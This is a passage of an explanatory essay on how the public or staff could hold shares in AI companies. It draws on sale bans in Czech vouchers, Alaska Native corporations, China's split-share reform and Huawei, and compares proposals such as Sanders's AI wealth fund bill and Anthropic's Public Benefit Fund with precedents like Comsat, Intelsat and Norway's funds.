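Registrations surged in January 1992, when Viktor Kožený's private business, the Harvard funds, promised to buy people's shares back at a guaranteed minimum price and other funds then did the same. Harvard promised about ten times what the points had cost.

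Svejnar and Singer report that investment funds received 72% of all points and that the 13 largest received 56% of those. Thirteen fund managers therefore controlled about 40% of all points. The law limited funds under one manager to 20% of any company, but a few managers could still outvote everyone else if they cooperated.

Czech citizens didn't gain much from delegating their votes to funds. IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996) quotes an observer who found that the funds had done "relatively little" to supervise companies. It also reports that Austria's Creditanstalt had sold its Czech fund management business to Agrobanka, the country's largest privately owned bank. Such a sale transfers influence over many companies without any citizen selling a share. A ban on share sales would therefore also have to cover sales of the company that manages the shares.

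*Investment Funds in Mass Privatization* (1997), a World Bank note on both countries, calls the evidence discouraging. The funds either failed to raise the value of their holdings or didn't share the gains, and dividends were extremely low. *Investment Funds In Mass Privatization And Beyond* (Pistor and Spicer, 1996) reports that many funds went out of business, while others became holding companies or joined financial groups.

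Ownership also kept becoming more concentrated after the vouchers were gone. Kočenda and Valachy (2002), in *Firm Ownership Structures*, found that between 1996 and 1999 concentration rose among every type of owner except banks. Some of this concentration may have been useful, because scattered shareholders had supervised managers badly, but it ended the hope that ownership would stay spread among the public.

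### Alaska: more than fifty years without a market

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave land and money to new corporations in exchange for ending Native land claims. Alaska Natives alive on 18 December 1971 could become shareholders, typically with 100 shares in a regional corporation and often with shares in a village corporation too.

Holders can't sell or pledge this stock, and creditors can't seize it even in bankruptcy, according to *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations*. Congress originally set the ban to end after twenty years. As 1991 approached, Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, and persuaded Congress to keep the ban. Under *43 U.S.C. § 1629c Duration of Alienability Restrictions*, it now continues until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. No regional corporation's shareholders appear to have done so.

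This is good evidence that a sale ban can keep ownership within a community for a long time. But inheritance makes equal holdings less equal. If two people each hold 100 shares, and one has a single child while the other has five, the only child inherits 100 shares and each of the five inherits 20.

Under the U.S. Congress's *P.L. 92–203* (1971), as amended, heirs who are neither Natives nor descendants of Natives also get no vote with the regional shares they inherit. The votes return if the shares later pass to a Native or a descendant of a Native.

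Congress let shareholders decide whether people born after the 1971 cut-off should receive stock. Some corporations have issued it to them. In a corporation that hasn't, a 50-year-old may own no shares until she inherits some or a relative gives her some.

The ban harms shareholders who want to sell. According to a memorandum kept at the Reagan Library, the 1987 bill would deprive Natives of rights that other shareholders take for granted, and its voting procedures were too burdensome. The U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands* offers a partial remedy. A shareholder who votes to lift the ban and loses may demand payment for all her shares, but only if the other shareholders approve such payments at the same time.

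Because the shares can't be sold, managers don't have to worry about a falling share price or a hostile bid. Shareholders can replace the directors in elections, but only if enough of them take part. The ban was also easier for the corporations to adopt than it would be for an AI firm, because they started with land and government money and didn't have to sell stock to investors.

### China: the state held what nobody could trade

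When Chinese state companies listed in the 1990s, they typically sold about a third of their shares to investors who could trade them. The state or bodies it owned kept most of the rest. These non-tradable shares carried the same votes and dividends, but their holders couldn't sell them on the stock exchange.

The controlling shareholder could not profit from a rise in the share price by selling its shares on the market. According to *Split Share Structure Reform, Corporate Governance, and the Foreign Share Discount Puzzle*, state shareholders therefore had little incentive to make managers raise the company's value.

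In 2001, the government tried and failed to let these shares trade without compensating other investors. Those investors had paid high prices partly because so few shares were for sale, and they stood to lose when more came onto the market. In the reform that began in 2005, each company's holders of non-tradable shares had to offer compensation, and holders of tradable shares had to approve the offer by two-thirds of the votes they cast.

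The usual payment was about three shares for every ten tradable shares an investor owned. In a company with 67 state shares and 33 tradable ones, the state would hand over about 10 and keep 57, so it would still have a majority after it gained the right to sell. According to *Privatization and risk sharing*, payments were larger where the two sides gained more from sharing risk and where the extra shares affected the price more.

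Mutual funds seem to have bargained poorly for their savers. Compensation was lower where funds owned more of the tradable stock, especially in state-owned companies, perhaps because officials could press fund managers to accept terms quickly.

After the reform, foreign investors bought Chinese shares at a smaller discount, and the discount shrank most in companies with more state ownership or more restricted shares. Listed companies' output and profits also rose. The Chinese economy and stock market were booming at the time, so the reform can't explain all of these changes. Still, the smaller discount fits the view that investors had distrusted controlling owners who didn't care about the share price.

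### Huawei: profits for staff, votes through a committee

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, has long said that its employees own it. According to NCEO (2019), an American organisation that studies employee ownership, Huawei's staff have claims on about 99% of the company's equity value, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns the rest. But a trade union committee is the registered owner of the shares in Huawei's holding company.

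The China Project's *Who owns Huawei?* (2019) explains that employees have contracts for virtual stock, which entitle them to part of the profits. They can't sell the stock to anyone else, and Huawei normally buys it back when they leave. In the early 2000s, two former employees sued over the buyback price and lost.

Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, concluded that Huawei's employees neither own nor control it. They wrote that if its union committee works like other Chinese unions, which answer to the state, Huawei might be "effectively state-owned". According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei replied that the committee existed to meet a legal requirement and only oversaw after-hours activities such as badminton and hiking.

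Other writers have argued that the committee holds the shares on the employees' behalf. Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?* presents a paper that supports this view, citing a Supreme People's Court opinion that a share's registered holder isn't always its real owner. Balding apparently replied that Huawei itself calls the shares virtual and that Chinese courts have regularly ruled against employees who claimed real ones (Pekingnology, *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei*).

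Balding and Clarke seem right that the staff lack an owner's ordinary legal rights. Their suggestion of state ownership is much weaker because it assumes that the union committee makes its own decisions, and Clarke has since called it hypothetical. Huawei says that employees elect representatives who choose the board. That could give staff real influence, but Ren has a veto over some major decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell how freely staff choose the candidates.

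An AI firm could copy Huawei's arrangement and pay its staff most of the profits while a small committee held all their votes. A large technology company can also do without outside shareholders, as Huawei does by raising money from its staff and paying for much of its research out of earnings. Anthropic could not fund itself this way because its profits are too small relative to its commitments.

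### What is a share worth to someone who can't sell it?

A shareholder who can't sell gets only the dividends. If a share will pay $5 a year forever, an investor who wants a 5% return values it at 5 / 0.05 = $100. A shareholder who pays 20% interest on her debts values it at 5 / 0.20 = $25. She would sell at $60 and the investor would buy, but a ban on sales stops them. The best argument for the ban is that it also stops her from selling at $30 to somebody who knows that the share is worth $100.

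If the company spends everything on computing and never pays a dividend, the share gives her no money. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends for many years. Without market trades, she also can't easily check whether a price the company offers her is fair.

A sale ban also doesn't prevent dilution. If citizens own 20% of Larch and the company issues new shares in five funding rounds, each giving new investors a fifth of the company, the citizens' stake falls to about 6.6% even if none of them sells. Larch could promise to keep them at 20%, but its other owners would bear all the dilution, and new investors would pay less for their shares.

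### Which AI shares are already hard to sell?

AI firms mostly put temporary limits on selling shares that carry economic rights and lasting limits on selling shares that carry control. Anthropic's lock-up, for example, releases insiders' stock in stages, the last of which comes after the company reports its results for the second quarter of 2027. According to Financial Express, the lock-up does not cover the shares Anthropic sold to suppliers, although securities law still restricts their resale.

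Before the listing, Anthropic also restricted transfers of its private shares. It warned that unauthorised investment vehicles and digital tokens based on those shares were void, according to Allocations, which serves private investors. People had evidently tried to trade claims on shares they couldn't trade directly, so a ban on selling citizen shares would need to cover such claims too.

Anthropic doesn't offer the public its Class F and Class T shares, which give the co-founders and the trust their control. This restriction protects the power of a few founders and trustees, but a citizen share would have to protect the power of millions of people.

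Anthropic has also put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citizens don't hold the fund's shares or get a vote through it.

### What would a citizen or staff share need?

Holders of non-tradable shares in an AI firm would need their own seats on the board, because their portion of the ordinary vote would shrink as the firm issued new shares. Larch's charter could let citizens elect two of its seven directors, with one vote per person, however small their stake became. Holders should elect those directors themselves, or at least be able to elect and dismiss whoever votes on their behalf. A public wealth fund could hold the shares instead, but citizens would then depend on whoever appointed its managers.

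The share would also need to pay something. Larch could promise holders a small fraction of its revenue, so they would be paid even in years without a profit. These payments would leave less money for computing, so investors would want to know the amount in advance.

The charter would have to specify what happens to shares when a holder dies or leaves. Citizen shares could expire at death, with a new one issued to each person who reaches adulthood, so that holdings stayed equal. Staff would probably need a buyback at a price set by an independent valuer, since Huawei's former employees had little protection if they disliked the price the company set. But if employees who leave in a year hold $3 billion of Larch's shares, the company must find $3 billion in cash or pay them in instalments.

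The ban would also have to cover loans, proxies that holders can't withdraw, and contracts that sell future payouts. Otherwise a buyer could pay each citizen $50 today for her vote and all her future dividends while leaving the share in her name.

Finally, someone must be able to change the rule if it works badly. Alaska lets the shareholders of each corporation decide. If Larch did the same, a buyer could campaign to end the ban and offer every holder cash on the day it was lifted. To guard against that, the charter might require a large majority in two votes held several years apart.

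## What would a public stake in AI firms consist of?

A public stake in an AI firm could be a claim on its profits, a block of votes, or both. Most proposals would give the public money but no votes. The main exception is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June 2026, under which a federal commission would cast half the votes in every sizeable AI company. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund already holds shares, but Anthropic owns the fund and decides who gets the money.

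### What would each person get?

Suppose the public owns a fraction *f* of a company worth *V*, and the stake pays out a fraction *y* of its value each year. If *P* people share the money equally, each gets

*f* × *V* × *y* / *P*.

| Public stake | Value | Value per American (340 million people) | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one firm worth $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | About $220 | About $9 |
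| 5% of five such firms | $375 billion | About $1,100 | About $44 |
| The fund in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | About $20,600 | About $820 |

A 4% payout is high for companies that spend so much on computing. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so for now a fund holding its stock could raise that much only by selling shares.

### Two forerunners

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Under their illustrative schedule, a firm would donate 1% of its profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of its profit between 1% and 10% of world output, and 50% of any profit above that.

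If world output is $120 trillion, a firm that made this promise would give about $0.8 billion if it earned $200 billion, and about $251 billion, or roughly $30 per person worldwide, if it earned $2.4 trillion. The main attraction is that the promise costs a firm almost nothing when it signs, but no frontier firm appears to have signed one. The promise also leaves all voting power with its current holders.

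Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay it 2.5% of their value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Each adult would receive money and shares, which Altman estimated could be worth $13,500 a year within a decade.

After *n* years, the existing owners would hold 0.975<sup>*n*</sup> of a company, which is 78% after ten years and half after about 27. Unlike Rudolf Meidner's Swedish plan, which took shares in proportion to profit, the tax would collect stock even from companies that lose money. Altman also wanted the government to refuse to enforce contracts in which people sold their future payments, which would close one of the gaps in a sale ban.

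### Half the stock of every sizeable AI firm

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold is low, and the definition also covers chipmakers and data-centre owners, although Sanders describes the targets as the largest AI companies.

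Companies would pay in new shares. If Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section, has 100 shares, it would issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 200. In general, for the Treasury to hold a fraction *p* of a company with *N* shares, the company must issue

*N* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

A company that underpaid would have to raise the Treasury's stake to 60%. Larch would have to issue 150 new shares to do so. The old owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent about half as much of the company.

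Companies that run other businesses alongside AI would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. An AI company also couldn't have an owner engaged in any other business. Taken literally, the second rule would stop a retailer such as Amazon from owning part of Anthropic.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and its first payment at more than $1,000 a person. The payment would be made once a year and equals 5% of each person's $20,600 share of the fund. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, gave the figure as $1,000 a month in its headline, which would require a fund of about $82 trillion at the same 5% rate.

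Current shareholders, including many ordinary savers, would pay for the public stake. Someone with $41,000 of stock in the taxed companies would lose about $20,500 and gain a claim worth about the same. People with less stock would, on paper, gain more than they lost.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though it found supporters of the general idea in both parties and in the industry. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and a member will have to reintroduce it.

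### Who would cast the public's votes?

Under the bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI casts the votes. Citizens don't elect its members, although Fortune described the plan as giving ordinary Americans voting rights. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. At most four may belong to the same party. Members serve five years, and the President can dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

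The minority party has only a right to be consulted, and only on five of the seats, though Sanders's office calls these lists bipartisan. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could appoint four of its own people and choose which three outsiders joined them.

The Treasury would receive half of each share class, including the classes that founders and guardians use to control the companies. The table shows the result if the companies, or the AI businesses they spun off, kept their present share classes.

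| Company | Votes for directors now | Votes under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg 61% | Commission 50%, Zuckerberg about 31%, others about 20% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin 53% | Commission 50%, Page and Brin about 26%, others about 24% |
| OpenAI | Foundation appoints all directors | Foundation and commission each have half of the class that appoints them |
| Anthropic, seats chosen by shareholders | Founders about 61% when they agree | Commission 50%, founders about 31%, others about 19% |
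| Anthropic, seats chosen by the trust | Trust | Trust and commission each have half of the class |

With half the votes, the commission could in principle block a decision but couldn't pass one alone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders accordingly promised the government equal representation on each board.

The bill could easily give the commission more than that. It requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, and some shareholders never vote. At Meta's 2026 meeting, about four-fifths of the votes that Zuckerberg didn't hold were present. With the same turnout under the bill, everyone else would cast about 46% of the votes against the commission's 50%, so the commission could fill every seat.

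OpenAI and Anthropic might end up in deadlock instead. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the commission each held one of two Class T shares and backed different candidates, neither would win. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a deadlock would favor the current directors. The trust already lacks full control of its four seats, because it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of those directors, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026). The Associated Press expects the founders to control that committee.

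The commission would have more freedom than ordinary shareholders' representatives. Its directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. If Larch's testers wanted four more months to test, these directors could vote for the delay even if it cost billions.

But the commission is barred from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. Suppose testers at four rival firms all ask for four more months. Each firm would prefer to wait if the others did too, but a commission that imposed the same delay on all four might break the law. The ban is justified because one body with half the votes in every firm could otherwise run the industry as a cartel, but it would also make a race between the firms harder to stop.

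### Where would the cash come from?

A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The fund could get this from dividends, but other shareholders receive the same dividend on each share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all.

The fund could also sell stock, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after the first year and to about 30% after ten, because the tax doesn't replace the shares it sells. The commission would lose its guaranteed power to block shareholder decisions with the first sale. Unless the companies become profitable enough to pay large dividends, raising public money from the stake would therefore mean giving up some public control.

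Payments would also rise and fall with share prices. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the $1,000 payment would still halve if their value did. The bill's list of precedents includes Alaska's oil fund, whose yearly payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

### OpenAI's fund and donated stakes

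OpenAI made a milder proposal in April 2026, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Corsummit reports that AI companies would provide part of the national fund's initial money, and that the fund would invest in other businesses as well as AI firms.

Spreading a public fund's money beyond AI firms protects citizens if those firms fail, but reduces their gain if a few AI firms take most of the growth. Suppose a $100 billion fund puts a fifth of its money into AI firms. If those firms grow tenfold and everything else stays flat, the fund reaches $280 billion. With all its money in AI firms, it would have reached $1 trillion.

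OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its paper by June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it announced grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop the ideas (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The grants pay for policy work and don't give the public any stock.

A fund of this kind wouldn't affect who controls OpenAI unless the company also changed its charter. Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors, so a public fund with 20% of the ordinary shares would have no more say over the board than Microsoft or SoftBank has.

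AI firms and the Trump administration have also discussed donated stakes. A company could donate shares quickly and without a legal fight over a tax. But the company would set the terms, and it would presumably prefer to give nonvoting shares. A 5% nonvoting stake would reduce the other owners' claim on profits by a twentieth without changing the company's board.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

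On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund might give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI affects. It can't use its shares for lobbying or political donations. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the plan then still needed shareholders' approval. By mid-November Anthropic had transferred 846,840,960 Class N shares to the fund, Infobae reports.

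At the 20 November closing price of $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), those shares were worth about $75 billion. This almost exactly matches the first row of the table at the start of this section, about $220 for each American.

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first milestone is about $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The figures below assume that the board always adds the full 2%, the fund gives nothing away, and the number of other shares stays the same.

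| Share price | Fund's part of the company | Fund's value | Per American | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | 5% | $70 billion | $207 | $8 |
| $124.50 | 7% | $151 billion | $443 | $18 |
| $186.75 | 9% | $297 billion | $874 | $35 |
| $280.13 | 11% | $557 billion | $1,638 | $66 |

The board can decline to add anything, so the later rows are possibilities.

Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so a dividend on the fund's Anthropic shares would only move money from one part of Anthropic to another. The public gains only when the fund donates shares or the proceeds from selling them, which then dilutes Anthropic's other shareholders. The fund is therefore closer to a large donations budget than to a public shareholding. Its first commitment is $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers, according to UA.News. That is less than 0.3%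 of the fund's value.

Elon Musk suggested that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Each American would get about two and a half shares, which Anthropic couldn't take back. If the shares became ordinary voting stock on transfer, as Class N shares generally do when their holder sells them, the public would have about 5% of the general votes. The founders' Class F share would adjust to keep its 50.1%, so the public could never change a result when the founders' company voted as a block.

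Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their holdings, worth about $112 billion, a pledge that Canelakes (2026) calls *'Voluntary, revocable'* in her title. In October, The New Indian Express reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* that about half of the staff had joined a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate. The company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees. TechCrunch estimates, according to UA.News, that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add about $53 billion. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and the matching scheme together amount to roughly 20% of its shares.

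That would be one of the largest transfers of wealth to charity in history if the donors keep their promises and the share price holds. The donors choose the recipients, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the staff's money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good. Those may be excellent causes, but people who lose their jobs to AI have no say in choosing them.

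### Data equity and personal accounts

RadicalxChange, a foundation started by the economist Glen Weyl, bases the public's claim on data. It has long promoted *data coalitions*, which would bargain with companies on behalf of the people who supply the data. *Data equity* would give shares in the company to those contributors, while *public equity* would give them to the public as a whole.

Deciding how much stock each contributor should get is difficult. Suppose a model learned from 15 trillion words, and the people who wrote them shared 5% of a $1.5 trillion firm. If every word counted equally, the author of a 100,000-word novel would receive $500 of stock, and the owner of a spam site with a billion words would receive $5 million. Paying by quality would require someone to judge it. Public equity avoids the problem by treating everyone alike.

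Sanders's bill relies on a similar argument, since its findings describe AI as a product of humanity's collective intelligence. Yet only Americans would get the money. If the $7 trillion were divided equally among everyone alive, each share would be worth about $850.

Data equity could transfer some control if a coalition voted its members' shares as a block. The coalition could also withhold new data, which might give it more power than its votes, since a founder with a majority can ignore a coalition that holds 5%. Withholding data would work only if the law protected the refusal and the firm had no good substitute.

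In October 2026 The News International also reported a plan to let Americans share in AI's gains through stock accounts. A later government would find it harder to divert money from accounts in people's own names than from a common fund. But if the accounts hold index funds, the fund managers normally cast the shareholder votes, and they already own large blocks of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. If people can sell their shares freely, the shares may also gradually pass to richer buyers.

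| Scheme | Who pays | Who holds the stake | Who gets votes | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The firm, from very large profits | Nobody | Nobody new | People and causes worldwide |
| American Equity Fund | Large companies' shareholders, and landowners | A national fund, then citizens | Depends on the shares | American adults |
| Sanders's bill | AI companies' shareholders | A Treasury fund | A federal commission | Americans, as Congress decides |
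| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | AI companies in part | A national fund | Nobody new at OpenAI, under its present charter | Citizens |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's other shareholders | A company that Anthropic owns | Nobody new | Causes that Anthropic chooses |
| Data equity | AI companies' shareholders | Contributors or their coalition | Depends on the shares | Contributors |

### Is it a tax or a seizure?

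Reason calls the Sanders bill a seizure of property. It objects that the bill would override company charters and make firms create and surrender stock regardless of what their shareholders wanted. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the bill offers no payment.

Supporters can answer that Congress has broad power to tax and that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. But this tax is unusual because the company must pay it in a particular kind of property rather than cash. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal programme that required growers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. That programme wasn't a tax, so the ruling doesn't settle the question, but shareholders' lawyers would certainly cite it.

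### Would investors stop paying?

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including shares for staff. Whenever a company sold a share to an investor, it would have to issue another to the Treasury for nothing.

OpenAI's March 2026 funding round shows what a public stake could cost. The company was valued at $730 billion before investors added $122 billion. Under the bill, the Treasury and the private owners would each have held a $365 billion stake before that investment.

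| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | $365 billion | $426 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $365 billion | $304 billion |
| New investors | – | $122 billion |

The earlier private owners lose $61 billion, half of what the company raised, to the Treasury. The Treasury gains half of the new money at any valuation, so this works like a 50% tax on raising capital by selling shares. For firms that depend on such sales, this recurring tax would probably do more damage than the first transfer, which falls on money investors have already spent.

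Companies would respond by borrowing, since the bill taxes equity but not debt. Lenders and suppliers, who don't answer to the public either, would then gain influence over the firms, as Broadcom has through Anthropic's chip notes. A simple fix would be to keep the initial tax and drop the later ones, but each new funding round would then dilute the public's stake.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that the bill would slow innovation. Sanders might not disagree, since his office says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". They differ over whether slower development is a drawback, which depends on how dangerous the technology is.

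### Can the government regulate a company it owns?

A government that holds half of an AI firm earns money when the firm does well. If a safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, the yearly payment would fall by about $103 a person, and politicians who voted for the rule would have to explain the cut to families across the country.

One reply is that the government already has such an interest, because it takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. Citizens, unlike most shareholders, would also suffer from an AI accident whether or not they owned stock. And the commission must promote public safety as well as the fund's solvency. These points have some force, but a named payment to each household is politically much harder to cut than tax revenue that nobody receives personally. A stake that paid nothing for its first ten years would create less of this pressure, but it would be less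 popular.

Donated stakes are a reason for caution because the company could benefit from giving them. A government that owns part of a company may hesitate to fine it, break it up or let it fail. If the company thinks such measures would otherwise cost it 10% of its value on average, and giving the public a 5% stake makes them half as likely, the gift pays for itself.

Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and would be under more pressure to do so if 340 million people owned part of the company. Anthropic's fund creates less of this pressure than a national dividend would, because nobody outside the company has a right to a payment from it. To counter the suspicion that its gift was meant to win favours from regulators, a donor could give voting shares to a body it had no part in choosing and agree in writing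 that the gift entitled it to none.

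## What happened when states held shares in important companies?

The size of a government's stake has not reliably predicted how much the government interferes. Norway owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and mostly leaves business decisions to the board. The US government has no claim on US Steel's profits, yet the company needs its permission to close a plant. Politicians have refrained from interfering mainly where published rules limited what they could do with the state's shares. Those rules can fail, and some of Norway's have been under pressure since 2025.

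### Comsat: public directors without public shares

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a profit-making company, and the government owned none of it. The act, reproduced in *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* from Japan's space agency, JAXA, still had the president appoint three of the fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. Communications carriers such as AT&T elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six.

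Congress also tried to stop anyone from taking over Comsat. The carriers together could own at most half of the voting stock, and no carrier could vote for more than three directors. No other shareholder could own more than 10%.

The president's three directors could decide a vote while the seats were split this way. A majority was eight, so if the carriers' six directors disagreed with the other shareholders' six, neither group could win without support from the president's directors. If each group voted as a block, all three had equal voting power, with a Banzhaf index of one-third each.

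That changed with a 1969 amendment, reproduced in JAXA's *Miscellaneous*, which moved board seats from the carriers to the other shareholders as the carriers sold their shares.

| Carriers' share of the voting stock | Carriers' seats | Other shareholders' seats | President's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or more | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 40% to 45% | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 35% to 40% | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 8% to 15% | 1 | 11 | 3 |
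| Under 8% | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Once the carriers owned less than 40%, the other shareholders' directors had a majority by themselves. The president's directors could then change a result only if that majority was divided. Two citizen or staff directors at an AI firm could lose their influence in the same way while keeping their seats.

The government could also influence Comsat from outside the boardroom. The attorney general could sue it for acting against the purposes of the act, and Comsat had to tell the State Department about its business negotiations abroad.

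### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964. At first Comsat had about 61% of the votes. A permanent treaty, in force from 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. If member *i* accounted for an amount *u<sub>i</sub>* of the traffic, its investment share was

*u<sub>i</sub>* / (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u<sub>n</sub>*).

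A member with 20% of the traffic therefore supplied about 20% of the capital, owned about 20% of Intelsat and had about 20% of the votes on its board. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. A very large user could block a decision unless nearly all the other board members supported it.

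This design kept each member's share of the votes close to its share of the equity. It also prevented the founding member from keeping control permanently. As traffic grew in other countries, Comsat's share fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s. But countries that made little use of the satellites had little say on the board, even if they had few other ways to make international calls.

Both arrangements ended because competitors appeared. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) explains that in the 1960s only a treaty organisation would take the financial risk. By 1999 a private rival, PanAmSat, had as many satellites as Intelsat (19), and undersea cables carried much of the traffic. The committee thought it unfair for Intelsat to keep a treaty body's legal privileges. It also thought that the limits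 on ownership of Comsat restricted the company's access to capital.

Congress used access to the American market to press Intelsat to privatise. The committee's bill would have barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it did so. In March 2000 Congress passed a milder law, which let those customers buy directly but limited Intelsat's expansion into additional services until it privatised. Comsat's special board rules lapsed on 17 March 2000, according to GovInfo, and the defence company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat that year. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Governments gave up their votes, but they still have a public services agreement with the company through a small treaty body, ITSO. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) describes the agreement.

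Limits like Comsat's would burden an AI firm more. Comsat had a monopoly on the American side of the business for decades, while an AI firm that couldn't sell more than 10% of its stock to one investor would have to compete from the start with firms that had no such limit.

### Norway: one large stake and thousands of small ones

Norway founded Equinor in 1972 under the name Statoil and listed it in 2001. The state owns 67% of the shares, just over the two-thirds it needs to change the company's articles by itself. But by policy, ministers and civil servants don't sit on the board, and the ministry that manages the shares isn't the one that regulates oil and gas. When environmental investors asked the company in 2009 to leave Canada's oil sands, the state voted against them and treated the question as one for the board. This restraint protects the company from politicians, but it also means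 that majority public ownership did little to change what the company does.

Norway invests its oil revenue through a separate sovereign wealth fund, set up in 1990. The fund has well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, and owns over 2% of all European shares (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). It is not allowed to hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, and it publishes how it votes.

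The fund also had a procedure for selling shares on ethical grounds. A Council on Ethics investigated companies and made recommendations, and the central bank's board decided whether to sell. After a sale, the council published its reasons in full. The council's head, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, credits this procedure with taking politics out of the decisions, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026).

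In 2025 Norway's wealth fund sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar because the Israeli military used its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that Norway's parliament paused such sales weeks later and that the fund has made none since. The Norwegian government denied that the pause was due to fear of upsetting the United States, although more than half of the fund's money is invested there. An unnamed source told Jewish Insider (2025) that American officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had put concerted pressure on Norway.

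The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, gave another reason. The old rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for Israel, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. Ten companies make up more than a fifth of the fund's share portfolio, and he argued that selling out of the largest would defeat the purpose of a broad fund. In October 2026 a government commission proposed ending the council's right to recommend exclusions. Brandtzæg said he would resign if the government accepted the proposal.

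The rules worked for two decades, until following them became expensive. A fund that held only AI companies would face this problem from the start, because it couldn't sell one of them without giving up a large part of its portfolio.

Alaska has protected the Alaska Permanent Fund better than the yearly dividend it pays residents. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund and bar politicians from spending the principal. The dividend began in 1982 under an ordinary law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The fund has small stakes in many companies, so the dividend gives Alaskans money without making them influential shareholders.

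### Golden shares: a veto without the money

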